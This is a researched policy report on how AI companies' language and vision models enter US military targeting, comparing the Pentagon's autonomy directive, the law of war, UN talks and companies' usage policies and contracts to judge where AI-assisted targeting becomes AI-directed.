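# AI-assisted and AI-directed targeting: what AI companies may provide to defence customers

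## How a military strike is decided, and what AI companies sell

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and deciding which weapon or other action to use against it. Armed forces have long used software for parts of this work. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment in using artificial intelligence to search drone footage. Maven has since become the Pentagon's main software for targeting and command, and it now includes commercial language models similar to those that office workers and students use.

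In AI-assisted targeting, AI supplies detections, summaries or options and a person chooses the target. In AI-directed targeting, the AI's output in effect determines what a force attacks, whether or not a person formally approves it. The companies that sell AI to the Pentagon say their products fall in the first category. Judging that claim requires knowing how a strike is decided, because the human approval at issue comes late in a long process and much of the AI is used earlier.

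### From a request to a strike

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's public targeting manual for all the armed services, describes the American process in detail. It sets out what staffs should do, and commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, so it is a better guide to the intended process than to how staffs work under pressure. The manual divides the process into six phases, which may overlap. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses American, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases with much the same content.

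A commander starts by setting objectives and guidance: which kinds of target matter most, how sure the staff must be of a target's identity, and who else may approve targets. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes the sequence at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. The scenarios there for the war on Iran included bombing nuclear sites and toppling the government.

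Intelligence staff then build the lists, which can include thousands of possible targets, from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. Each possible target gets an electronic folder that records what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Putting an object, place or person forward in this way is called target nomination.

Two checks follow, vetting and validation. Vetting is an optional review by the intelligence agencies. Commanders ask for it when they see a high risk that the staff has misread a target, or when civilians may also use the site, and the result does not limit the commander's authority to strike. Every target should pass validation, in which a board compares it with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when troops may use force. Targets that pass go onto a joint target list, or onto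 a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on a certain weapon.

Staff keep a separate no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places. A place can lose this protection, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of a religious building that the enemy turns into a weapons store. A target can also become protected without anyone updating its folder. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left a building and families had moved in.

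The air, land and sea components nominate the validated targets they want to hit in a given period, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked list. The draft list usually has more targets than the force can reach, so planners draw a line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. A valid target below that line will probably not be hit that day, so a target's rank matters nearly as much as whether it is on the list.

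The next step is "weaponeering", the matching of weapons to targets. Specialists use software that calculates the probability of the damage they want from figures such as the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. The Air Force manual cautions that these results are statistical averages and do not predict what any single bomb will do. Related software estimates harm to civilians by simulating blast, heat and fragments, and can show the result on a map as a jagged shape that staff sometimes call a "splat". The Joint Chiefs' manual says a decision to risk civilian lives must not rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision moves up to the secretary of defense or the president.

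The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians. It also forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Military lawyers advise throughout the process, but they do not make the decision. A former American commander told The Economist that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander" and that the military lawyer sets out the consequences of a strike but does not forbid it.

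The commander then approves, changes or rejects the ranked list. Planners assign aircraft, munitions and timings, and the operations staff issue air tasking orders, which typically schedule missions two days ahead. Units plan their own missions and check that the target is still what the folder describes. If it is no longer a lawful target, they must call off the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

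Some targets turn up too late for this timetable. The manual has a faster procedure for these, called dynamic targeting, which normally takes place within the current 24-hour period. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The legal standards stay the same, but staff may know less about the target when they fire. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly the whole sequence after a much shorter approval. Soldiers often call the path from identifying a target to destroying it the "kill chain". Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI has vastly accelerated it.

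Blanchard and Bruun point out that a force uses violence during the execution phase, but the decision to use it can come from any earlier phase. An officer who approves a target is approving a folder, a priority ranking and a damage estimate that other people produced, often days earlier. This was true before AI, so a human approval at the end does not by itself show who or what chose the target.

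### Computer vision and language models

Targeting staff used databases and calculation software well before modern AI. The 2018 manual calls such automation "decision support technology" and urges commanders to automate steps where they can, but warns staff against relying on it for expertise. Blanchard and Bruun define a decision support system as one that gives a human decision-maker a description of a situation, a prediction of what may happen, or a recommended action. An autonomous weapon, once activated, finds and attacks targets without further human action. It works only in the execution phase, whereas decision support can be used in several phases.

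*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for judging particular systems instead of "AI" as a whole. Within decision support, it separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Intelligence software might show an analyst that a truck is parked by a warehouse, while nomination software would propose attacking the truck or the warehouse. The same underlying model may do both jobs, so knowing the kind of model is not enough to tell how it is being used.

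Computer-vision models work on images. Engineers train them on many labelled examples, often for one narrow task, until they can mark a vehicle or a missile launcher in new footage, which is called detection. The output is typically a box around the object, a label and a score for how well the object fits the label. To show why the Pentagon wanted such models, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery.

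Large language models work mainly on text. Their developers train them on broad collections of web pages, books and computer code, and the models can then summarise reports, answer questions in plain language and draft documents. In targeting, they mainly offer synthesis, which means combining many reports and data feeds into one account of what is where. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that staff once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

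An analyst checks a vision model's output differently from a language model's. Suppose a drone films a truck beside a warehouse. A vision model may label the truck a launcher, and an analyst who doubts the label can look at the picture. A language model may read forty reports about the warehouse and write that it is probably a missile store. To check that sentence, the analyst has to open the reports. If the summary left out a clinic next door that appears in one report, nothing on the screen would show the omission.

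Computer vision suits the steps that rest on imagery and language models the steps that rest on documents. Between them they could touch every stage:

| Step | Computer vision | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's request | Little use | Draft options for each scenario |
| Lists of targets and protected sites | Find and count objects; flag changes at a site | Combine reports; search old files; draft a nomination |
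| Weapon matching and damage estimates | Mark nearby buildings and vehicles | Fetch and explain results from the weapons software |
| Legal review | Show signs of civilian presence | Retrieve rules; draft the written case |
| Plan and orders | Little use | Compare courses of action; draft orders |
| Strike | Re-identify and follow the target | Summarise incoming reports |
| Damage assessment | Compare images from before and after | Draft the assessment |

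It is harder to establish how AI is used than how it could be used. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists AI-enabled tools for fusing intelligence, tracking objects and people, generating courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating civilian harm and assessing strikes. It notes that the degree of automation varies by task, but does not sort the tools by type of model. Some of the tools are neither vision nor language models. For example, the Maven Smart System has a recommendation algorithm that ranks aircraft and other assets for a given strike.

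Accounts of the language model's role differ in emphasis. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Anthropic's model Claude as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other modules and does not directly recommend targets. According to CSIS, a former Maven technology chief thinks language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action, which brings them closer to the choice of targets.

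### From the model company to the military user

Four kinds of organisation are usually involved when a language model is used in a military strike. A model company trains the model. A cloud provider runs the computers, which for this work must be on classified networks. A contractor called an integrator builds the model into a larger system, connecting it to data feeds, maps and planning tools. A military unit then uses that system.

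Palantir integrates the Maven Smart System, and Amazon Web Services hosts it. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to the rest of the system. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. It also signed a contract directly with the Pentagon in July 2025, so one company's model can reach the same users under two sets of terms.

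The arrangement also divides the decision about what the model is used for among several parties. According to CSIS, Palantir's platform includes one tool for building new functions on language models without writing code, and another that provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information. Anthropic trains a general-purpose model, and someone further down the supply chain decides whether it will summarise intercepted messages or rank buildings for attack. A model company can therefore describe its product accurately and still be wrong about what the finished system does.

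A supplier's technology can stay in use after the supplier leaves. Google supplied detection algorithms for Project Maven, despite protests by its employees, until its contract ended in 2019. Lawfare reports that the Maven team kept using the algorithms, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Replacing a model can also be difficult. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that he could not easily replace Claude with other models, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

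The Pentagon has since taken on more suppliers. RUSI counts $800 million in 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In May 2026 the Associated Press reported agreements for classified networks with seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell both computing and models. Nvidia and Reflection make models with openly available components, which a customer can run and alter without the maker's continued involvement.

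The dispute is about where support ends. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, accepts military work but sought contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it secured similar assurances in its deal. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, but now supplies models for classified use. SpaceX has agreed to supply xAI's technology for classified use too, and Microsoft has long worked with the military on classified systems. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, says the system gives commanders a better view of the battlefield. The Pentagon says suppliers should permit any lawful use, within limits set by the law and the department's own rules, and its commanders say that people remain in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command,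 said in a March 2026 video quoted by DefenseScoop. Critics doubt that a final decision means much once software has listed the targets, ranked them and given the reasons. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person who over-relies on such a system can become a "passive approver" of its recommendations. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and Privacy International want companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force, including decision support, until binding international rules and effective safeguards exist.

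## Where law, doctrine and scholars place the line

American policy defines an autonomous weapon but not the point at which AI stops assisting the choice of a target and starts making it. Lawyers, diplomats and scholars locate that point differently, so a company's claim to sell only decision support can be true under one approach and false under another.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

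The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that fits this definition counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, put selected targets in order and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select targets. A "specific target group" has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a model of tank is too broad. An operator who fires a missile at a column that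 a drone has just filmed is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, but the weapon is autonomous if the operator sends it to look for any tank of a certain model.

For both kinds, the department requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, noted that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old text. The directive requires that the weapon allow for judgment, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Nor does it use the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must act before each attack. A commander who decides where, when and against what class of target to release an autonomous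 weapon may already have exercised enough judgment to satisfy the policy.

Most of the directive deals with testing and approval. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again when its software changes. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the weapon's technology and data. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before any unit receives it. The panel checks that the weapon will keep to the area and time the commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

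None of this bans a type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision put no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon's category depends largely on its intended use. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but enter service as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. An order could make such a weapon autonomous with no change to the machine, although the directive forbids commanders to do this without specific approval.

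For AI companies, the most important part of the directive may be its scope. It excludes "Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", along with cyber tools, mines and unarmed drones. If a program that ranks possible targets for an operator is part of an armed drone's controls, the testing rules apply to it, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers cueing and prioritising. The directive probably does not apply to the same program running in planning software at a headquarters. A contract that limits a company's model by citing the directive has the same gap.

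Headquarters software does fall under the Pentagon's general guidelines for responsible AI, but these carry less force. The department set out the guidelines' six tenets in a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who led a review of them for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, described the memo as "not a department instruction" in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Her team surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Officials on four projects said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey is better evidence that a project can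 go ahead without meeting the tenets than of how often this happens.

The Pentagon is rewriting both the directive and the targeting manual. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of Washington Post reporting.

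The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting manual in April 2026 without announcing or publishing it, so the latest public edition is still from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters saw the new text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. A chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop" and later "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", and that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A weapon that started attacks under human monitoring would still be autonomous under the 2023 directive. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The two accounts may both be accurate, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter describes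 future ones.

### What the law of war requires of people

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software helped to prepare it. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones, and the rule of proportionality bans excessive civilian harm. A third rule, precaution, requires them to take constant care to spare civilians and every feasible step to avoid harming them.

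In the earlier example, a language model read forty reports and called a warehouse a probable missile store. Distinction depends on whether that description is true on the day of the strike. Proportionality depends on who is nearby and on how much the missiles matter to the campaign, a judgment that none of the forty reports contains. Precaution depends on what the staff did to check, for example whether they opened the reports and found the clinic next door that the summary left out. A model can supply evidence on all of these points, but the people who plan, approve or carry out the attack still have the duty to decide.

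The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its position on its mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, sent in April 2025, it argues that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that software may inform this decision but must not replace it. The ICRC calls an officer who attacks solely on a system's output a "human rubber stamp". The officer ought to consider all the information reasonably available, including the output.

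The ICRC does not ask armed forces to give up decision support. It notes that some already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and suggests that AI could help gather public information about where civilians are in a city, or recognise the emblems that mark protected sites. Such tools could eventually make the law more demanding, because the duty of precaution covers what is feasible. If software can find a clinic in seconds, an attacker who did not look for one will have a weaker excuse.

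Whether lawyers must review the software itself is less settled. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons and new means or methods of warfare. The ICRC reads "methods" to include AI that influences how weapons are used, and recommends reviewing decision-making systems wherever they affect the use of weapons. On that reading, a program that ranks targets needs a legal review. But the United States has not joined the protocol, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews only for weapon systems, so a targeting program gets one under the directive only if someone classes it as part of a weapon. Turkey, which is also outside the protocol, told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026 that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations, according to a UN transcript.

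### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible new instrument. *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's working draft of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon fits this description even if an operator has set the parameters of the target.

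According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day of the September 2026 session that the latest description depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. A weapon falls outside the description only if people have also picked out a group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. This is close to the Pentagon's idea of a specific target group, but the UN's emphasis on capability goes further. A weapon that can act alone would count as autonomous at the UN even if its owner intended to use it only in a semi-autonomous way. Under Pentagon policy, that intention would exempt it from the senior review.

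In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but asked for further limits. The ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon targeting the bus might strike after the soldiers had left.

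The group moved the other way. American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards in about 15 hours of closed talks at the end of the session, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays The Washington Post. They cut a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably, a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. The last of these was probably the closest to AI-assisted targeting. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer its questions, RTVI reports. The experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4, their chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee.

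In November 2026 the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called the outcome a "significant achievement", and the ICRC, which regretted a missed opportunity. A month before the decision, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons will therefore exist for some time. The talks also do not cover software that only recommends targets.

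### Three tests and four cases

These texts, and the arguments about them, suggest three tests for telling assistance from direction.

The last-act test is based on who performs the final step before a weapon fires. It fits the Pentagon's definitions and the usual meaning of "human in the loop". It is easy to apply because a log can record who pressed the button, but it leaves out everything that happened before.

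The options test depends on who chose and ranked the possible targets. The directive offers it some support. It defines target selection as "The identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", and a program that puts a building on a strike list has arguably done that. The Pentagon evidently reads the definition differently, since it allows a semi-autonomous weapon to cue and rank targets while still treating the operator as the one who "selects" them.

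Under the real-choice test, the person who approved the strike must have had the time, information and freedom to decide otherwise. The test addresses the ICRC's worry that people will approve strikes without real review. It is the hardest test to apply, because an auditor would need to know how long the officer spent on the review, which documents the officer opened, and how superiors treat officers who refuse.

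| Case | Last act | Options and order | Real choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box drawn round a vehicle | Assisted | Assisted, if a person decides what to do about the vehicle | Assisted, if someone looks at the picture |
| A summary of reports on a building | Assisted | Assisted, if a person picked the building | Depends on whether anyone opens the reports |
| A ranked list of targets with coordinates | Assisted | Directed, unless people set narrow criteria | Depends on the time and evidence for each entry |
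| A weapon that picks its own target | Directed | Directed, within limits that people set | Usually directed, though the choice to activate it may be well informed |

A model that draws a box round a vehicle in an image is the clearest case of assistance, because the analyst can check the label against the picture. The case is less clear when there is too much imagery for anyone to watch, because people then see only what the model has marked. A launcher that the model misses escapes attack. An attack may also go ahead with a family in a courtyard if staff rely on the model to show signs of civilians and it misses them.

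With the summary, a person has picked the building and a person will approve the strike, so it counts as assistance under both the last-act test and the options test. But the summary may still determine the outcome. If it leaves out the clinic, the officer approves an attack on a warehouse that, as far as the officer knows, stands alone. Only the real-choice test reveals this problem, and only if someone asks what the officer read. The case matters a good deal for companies that sell language models, because summarising documents is the models' most obvious use and sounds harmless in a contract.

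The tests differ most sharply over ranked lists. Two officers might use the same software, one reading the evidence for each of thirty nominations in a day and rejecting eight, the other approving three hundred in an hour, at twelve seconds each. Both perform the last act, and both choose from options that software arranged. Only the real-choice test separates them, classing the first officer's targeting as AI-assisted and the second's as AI-directed. It also matters whether the list includes coordinates. If it only names a building, someone has to find it on a map and may notice what is around it, whereas a list with coordinates can pass straight to the people who assign the weapons.

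Critics could object that the options test is too broad, because junior staff have always drawn up target lists for commanders and nobody says that the staff direct the war. But a staff officer who ranks a building above a bridge has duties under the law of war, and the commander can question that officer and a court can call them as a witness. When a program does the ranking, no one with those duties may have considered the comparison. The objection is stronger if commanders write the criteria themselves, for example "launchers first, then radars, nothing within 500 metres of a hospital". The program then applies a human order of priority, and the narrower the criteria, the less it chooses. A language model that ranks targets from a general instruction to find the most important ones has much more room to choose.

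A weapon that picks its own target is an easy case under the last-act test but a harder one under the real-choice test. A ship's crew that switches on a defensive gun against incoming missiles may know a lot about what the gun will hit, and can usually stop it. That crew has arguably made a better-informed choice than the officer with twelve seconds per target, even though only the crew is using an autonomous weapon. That argument does not hold for a drone sent to search a town for vehicles of a certain type. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

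The last-act test is therefore clear in every case, but it puts the careful officer and the hurried one in the same category. The real-choice test separates them, but applying it requires facts about each decision that the seller of a model rarely has. Of the four cases, only the weapon is clearly subject to the directive.

### Whether decision support escapes the rules

In a submission to the UN, critics including Dorsey and Bo argue that global governance of AI decision support in targeting has fundamental gaps. They point out that the CCW talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, while armed forces are building decision support into targeting. These systems, they say, affect how far people can exercise judgment and control. Bo and Dorsey had already called such systems "unregulated" in the title of a 2024 article, which ICRAC, a group of scholars who campaign against autonomous weapons,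 cites in its own submission.

The law of war covers any attack that follows from an AI recommendation, so "unregulated" is too strong, but critics are right that there are few rules about the software itself. The makers of most autonomous weapons must show a senior panel that their systems account for risks to civilians, and no one has to do this for a ranking program. The difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because a flawed drone can hit the wrong truck, while a flawed ranking program can influence every strike in a campaign. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review of the debate, treats trust, rules of engagement, poor data and the ethics of systematic killing as part of the same problem.

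Some people who want more AI in the armed forces agree with part of this diagnosis. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system and update its definitions to match. CSIS wants to integrate the kill chain into the force through doctrine, training and closer work with industry, whereas Dorsey and colleagues are worried about human control. But the proposal would make it harder to argue that a program is outside the rules because it has no warhead. It would also be hard to carry out. If every database and map that contributes to a strike became part of a weapon, reviewers would have to examine most of a headquarters' computers and might not examine any of them closely.

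Defenders of decision support reply that people make mistakes too. Human analysts let target folders go out of date, as happened with the buildings in Gaza that Hamas had left. Software that flags a change at a site could prevent deaths from these errors, and the ICRC accepts that careful use of such systems may reduce harm to civilians. The right comparison is between staff with the software and staff without it, under the same time pressure.

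That is a good argument against a ban, but it does not show that any particular system is safe. The ICRC warns that an error in one system can spread to others that build on it, and that training data can quickly lose value once fighting starts, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. It also describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which is worse under stress. Experiments would have to measure how strong that tendency is among officers choosing targets. A model used by every unit can also repeat the same mistake everywhere, while human mistakes vary between analysts.

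Defenders also reply that responsibility stays with the commander. This is the Pentagon's public position, and it is sound as a statement of law. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, finds that Australia's coalition partners word their policies on AI and targeting in three different ways, all based on the same law. The article still treats the matter as unsettled, and offers five draft procedures for units because official doctrine has not yet provided them.

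Procedures matter because a commander can remain legally responsible for a strike and still have little ability to exercise that responsibility. An officer with a hundred folders to approve in a ten-hour shift, for example, has six minutes for each. Suppose one summary omits a clinic, the officer approves the strike, and patients die. An inquiry would ask whether the original reports were reasonably available. If they were, the officer failed in a duty that the workload made nearly impossible. If they were not, the officer may have done nothing unlawful, and the inquiry would have to turn to the commander who set the workload, the staff who chose the software, or the companies that built it.

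## What usage policies and contracts say

AI companies limit military use through usage policies and contracts. A usage policy is a public list of rules for all customers. A contract with a particular customer may incorporate, change or override those rules, and for the Pentagon the contract takes precedence. Only parts of these contracts are public. They come from the companies, a lawsuit and unnamed people who know the terms, so they show some of the terms a company was willing to sign, but not the full agreement.

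### Public rules and their exceptions

In 2023 the leading companies' published rules would have excluded most work on targeting. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" use of its models until 2024. Google had pledged not to offer technology meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but withdrew the pledge in 2025, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts. Anthropic kept its ban on weapons work but in 2024 began making exceptions for selected government agencies.

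Google's old pledge would probably have ruled out a program that ranks buildings for attack, even with an officer approving every strike, because the pledge depended on what a technology was for. The limits that companies now defend in their military work depend mostly on how much of a decision the machine takes over, so they can allow such a program if an officer is in charge.

The public rules for ordinary customers are still strict. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force since October 29, 2025, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use". National security work more generally requires OpenAI's "review and approval", which a defence ministry could seek. OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International in June 2026 that its policies had long barred customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions "without appropriate human review".

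Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids developing or operating software for the working parts of weapons systems, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". A separate passage on surveillance bars customers from using Claude to target or track people without their consent, and gives "battlefield management" as an example. These rules also apply to people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's product, so by default they would cover an officer using Claude through Palantir's software. But the policy lets Anthropic set different limits in government contracts if it judges the safeguards adequate.

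Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated March 16, explains this power. Its only example of an exception is foreign intelligence analysis, and the ban on "the design or use of weapons" stays in place. The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level on the company's risk scale. The page cannot be a full account of the Pentagon's terms, because less than three weeks earlier Anthropic's chief executive had listed operational planning and cyber operations among the department's uses of Claude.

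The help page does not settle how to classify intelligence analysis that is later used for targeting. A model that summarises forty reports about a warehouse is analysing foreign intelligence. If an officer then uses the summary to choose the warehouse as a target, the same work has arguably become part of the use of a weapon.

Google's current position is known mainly from its public statements. In April 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that AI should not be used for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The Pentagon could accept that condition without changing anything, since its own directive already calls for appropriate human judgment.

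### The agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build "agentic AI workflows", software that carries out a series of steps by itself, for various military missions. In the same public announcement, the office said it was giving staff access to recent generative models through platforms including the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software.

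The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of the contract documents through a lawsuit. The agreements called for prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The prototypes ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

Much of the text covers what the companies and the department would share with each other. The companies agreed to provide their best language models, advise the department on its AI strategy and brief it on how the models perform and where the technology is heading. In return they could receive test data for military uses and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". Google also agreed to report on the AI techniques of America's adversaries and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

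Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The companies would also forecast the risks of coming models, so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The Pentagon defends the arrangement by arguing that the companies know best what their next models will do. Both may be right, and giving an independent assessor the same access would address Khlaaf's objection better than excluding the companies.

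Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, argues that the papers cast doubt on the limits the companies later announced, because all four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". The phrase doesn't prove that much, since unarmed drones and cyber tools are also autonomous systems. The papers are better evidence of what the companies knew. A company that receives briefings on operational missions can hardly claim that it never foresaw a use in targeting, although it would not learn from those briefings which strikes its model had helped to prepare.

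Later versions of the agreements also added products whose descriptions the government blacked out. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. Staff at these headquarters, such as Central Command, build target lists.

### The January 2026 memo

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy (2026). He ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The uses in view included targeting, since one of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

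Under this standard a use is permitted if it breaks no law, and the department's own lawyers are the first to judge that, so the customer decides where the limits are. The best argument for the standard is legitimacy, since voters can replace a president but have no say over a company's board. The companies accept much of this. Anthropic's chief executive has written that the department "makes military decisions", and OpenAI's published principles leave such questions to accountable democratic institutions.

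The argument is weaker for targeting software than for weapons, because little law addresses the software. The law of war applies to each attack, but no American statute or treaty fixes how long an officer must spend on a target or how much of the evidence the officer must read. Other limits come from department policy, which the department can rewrite. Hegseth's memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is such a requirement, although the memo does not mention it. So if a contract permits whatever law and policy permit, the customer can remove some of its limits.

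Most suppliers accepted the "any lawful purpose" standard. In February, an official said the three companies besides Anthropic with 2025 agreements had already dropped, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users (The Decoder, *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models*, 2026). By early May, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that had agreed to that standard or similar terms, and Anthropic was the only AI lab refusing, according to Fortune (2026).

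In June the president extended the policy to the whole national security apparatus. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, including when they work as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

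### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic refused the standard over two uses, which Amodei (2026) identified in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that the company's contracts with the department had never included either, and defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

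Because that definition says "entirely", Amodei's exception may not cover a weapon that chooses a target and fires unless an operator stops it, since a person is still somewhere in the loop. The Pentagon's directive classes that weapon as autonomous. The word "and" means that the machine must both select and engage targets, so a model that selects every target in a campaign falls outside the definition as long as people launch the weapons.

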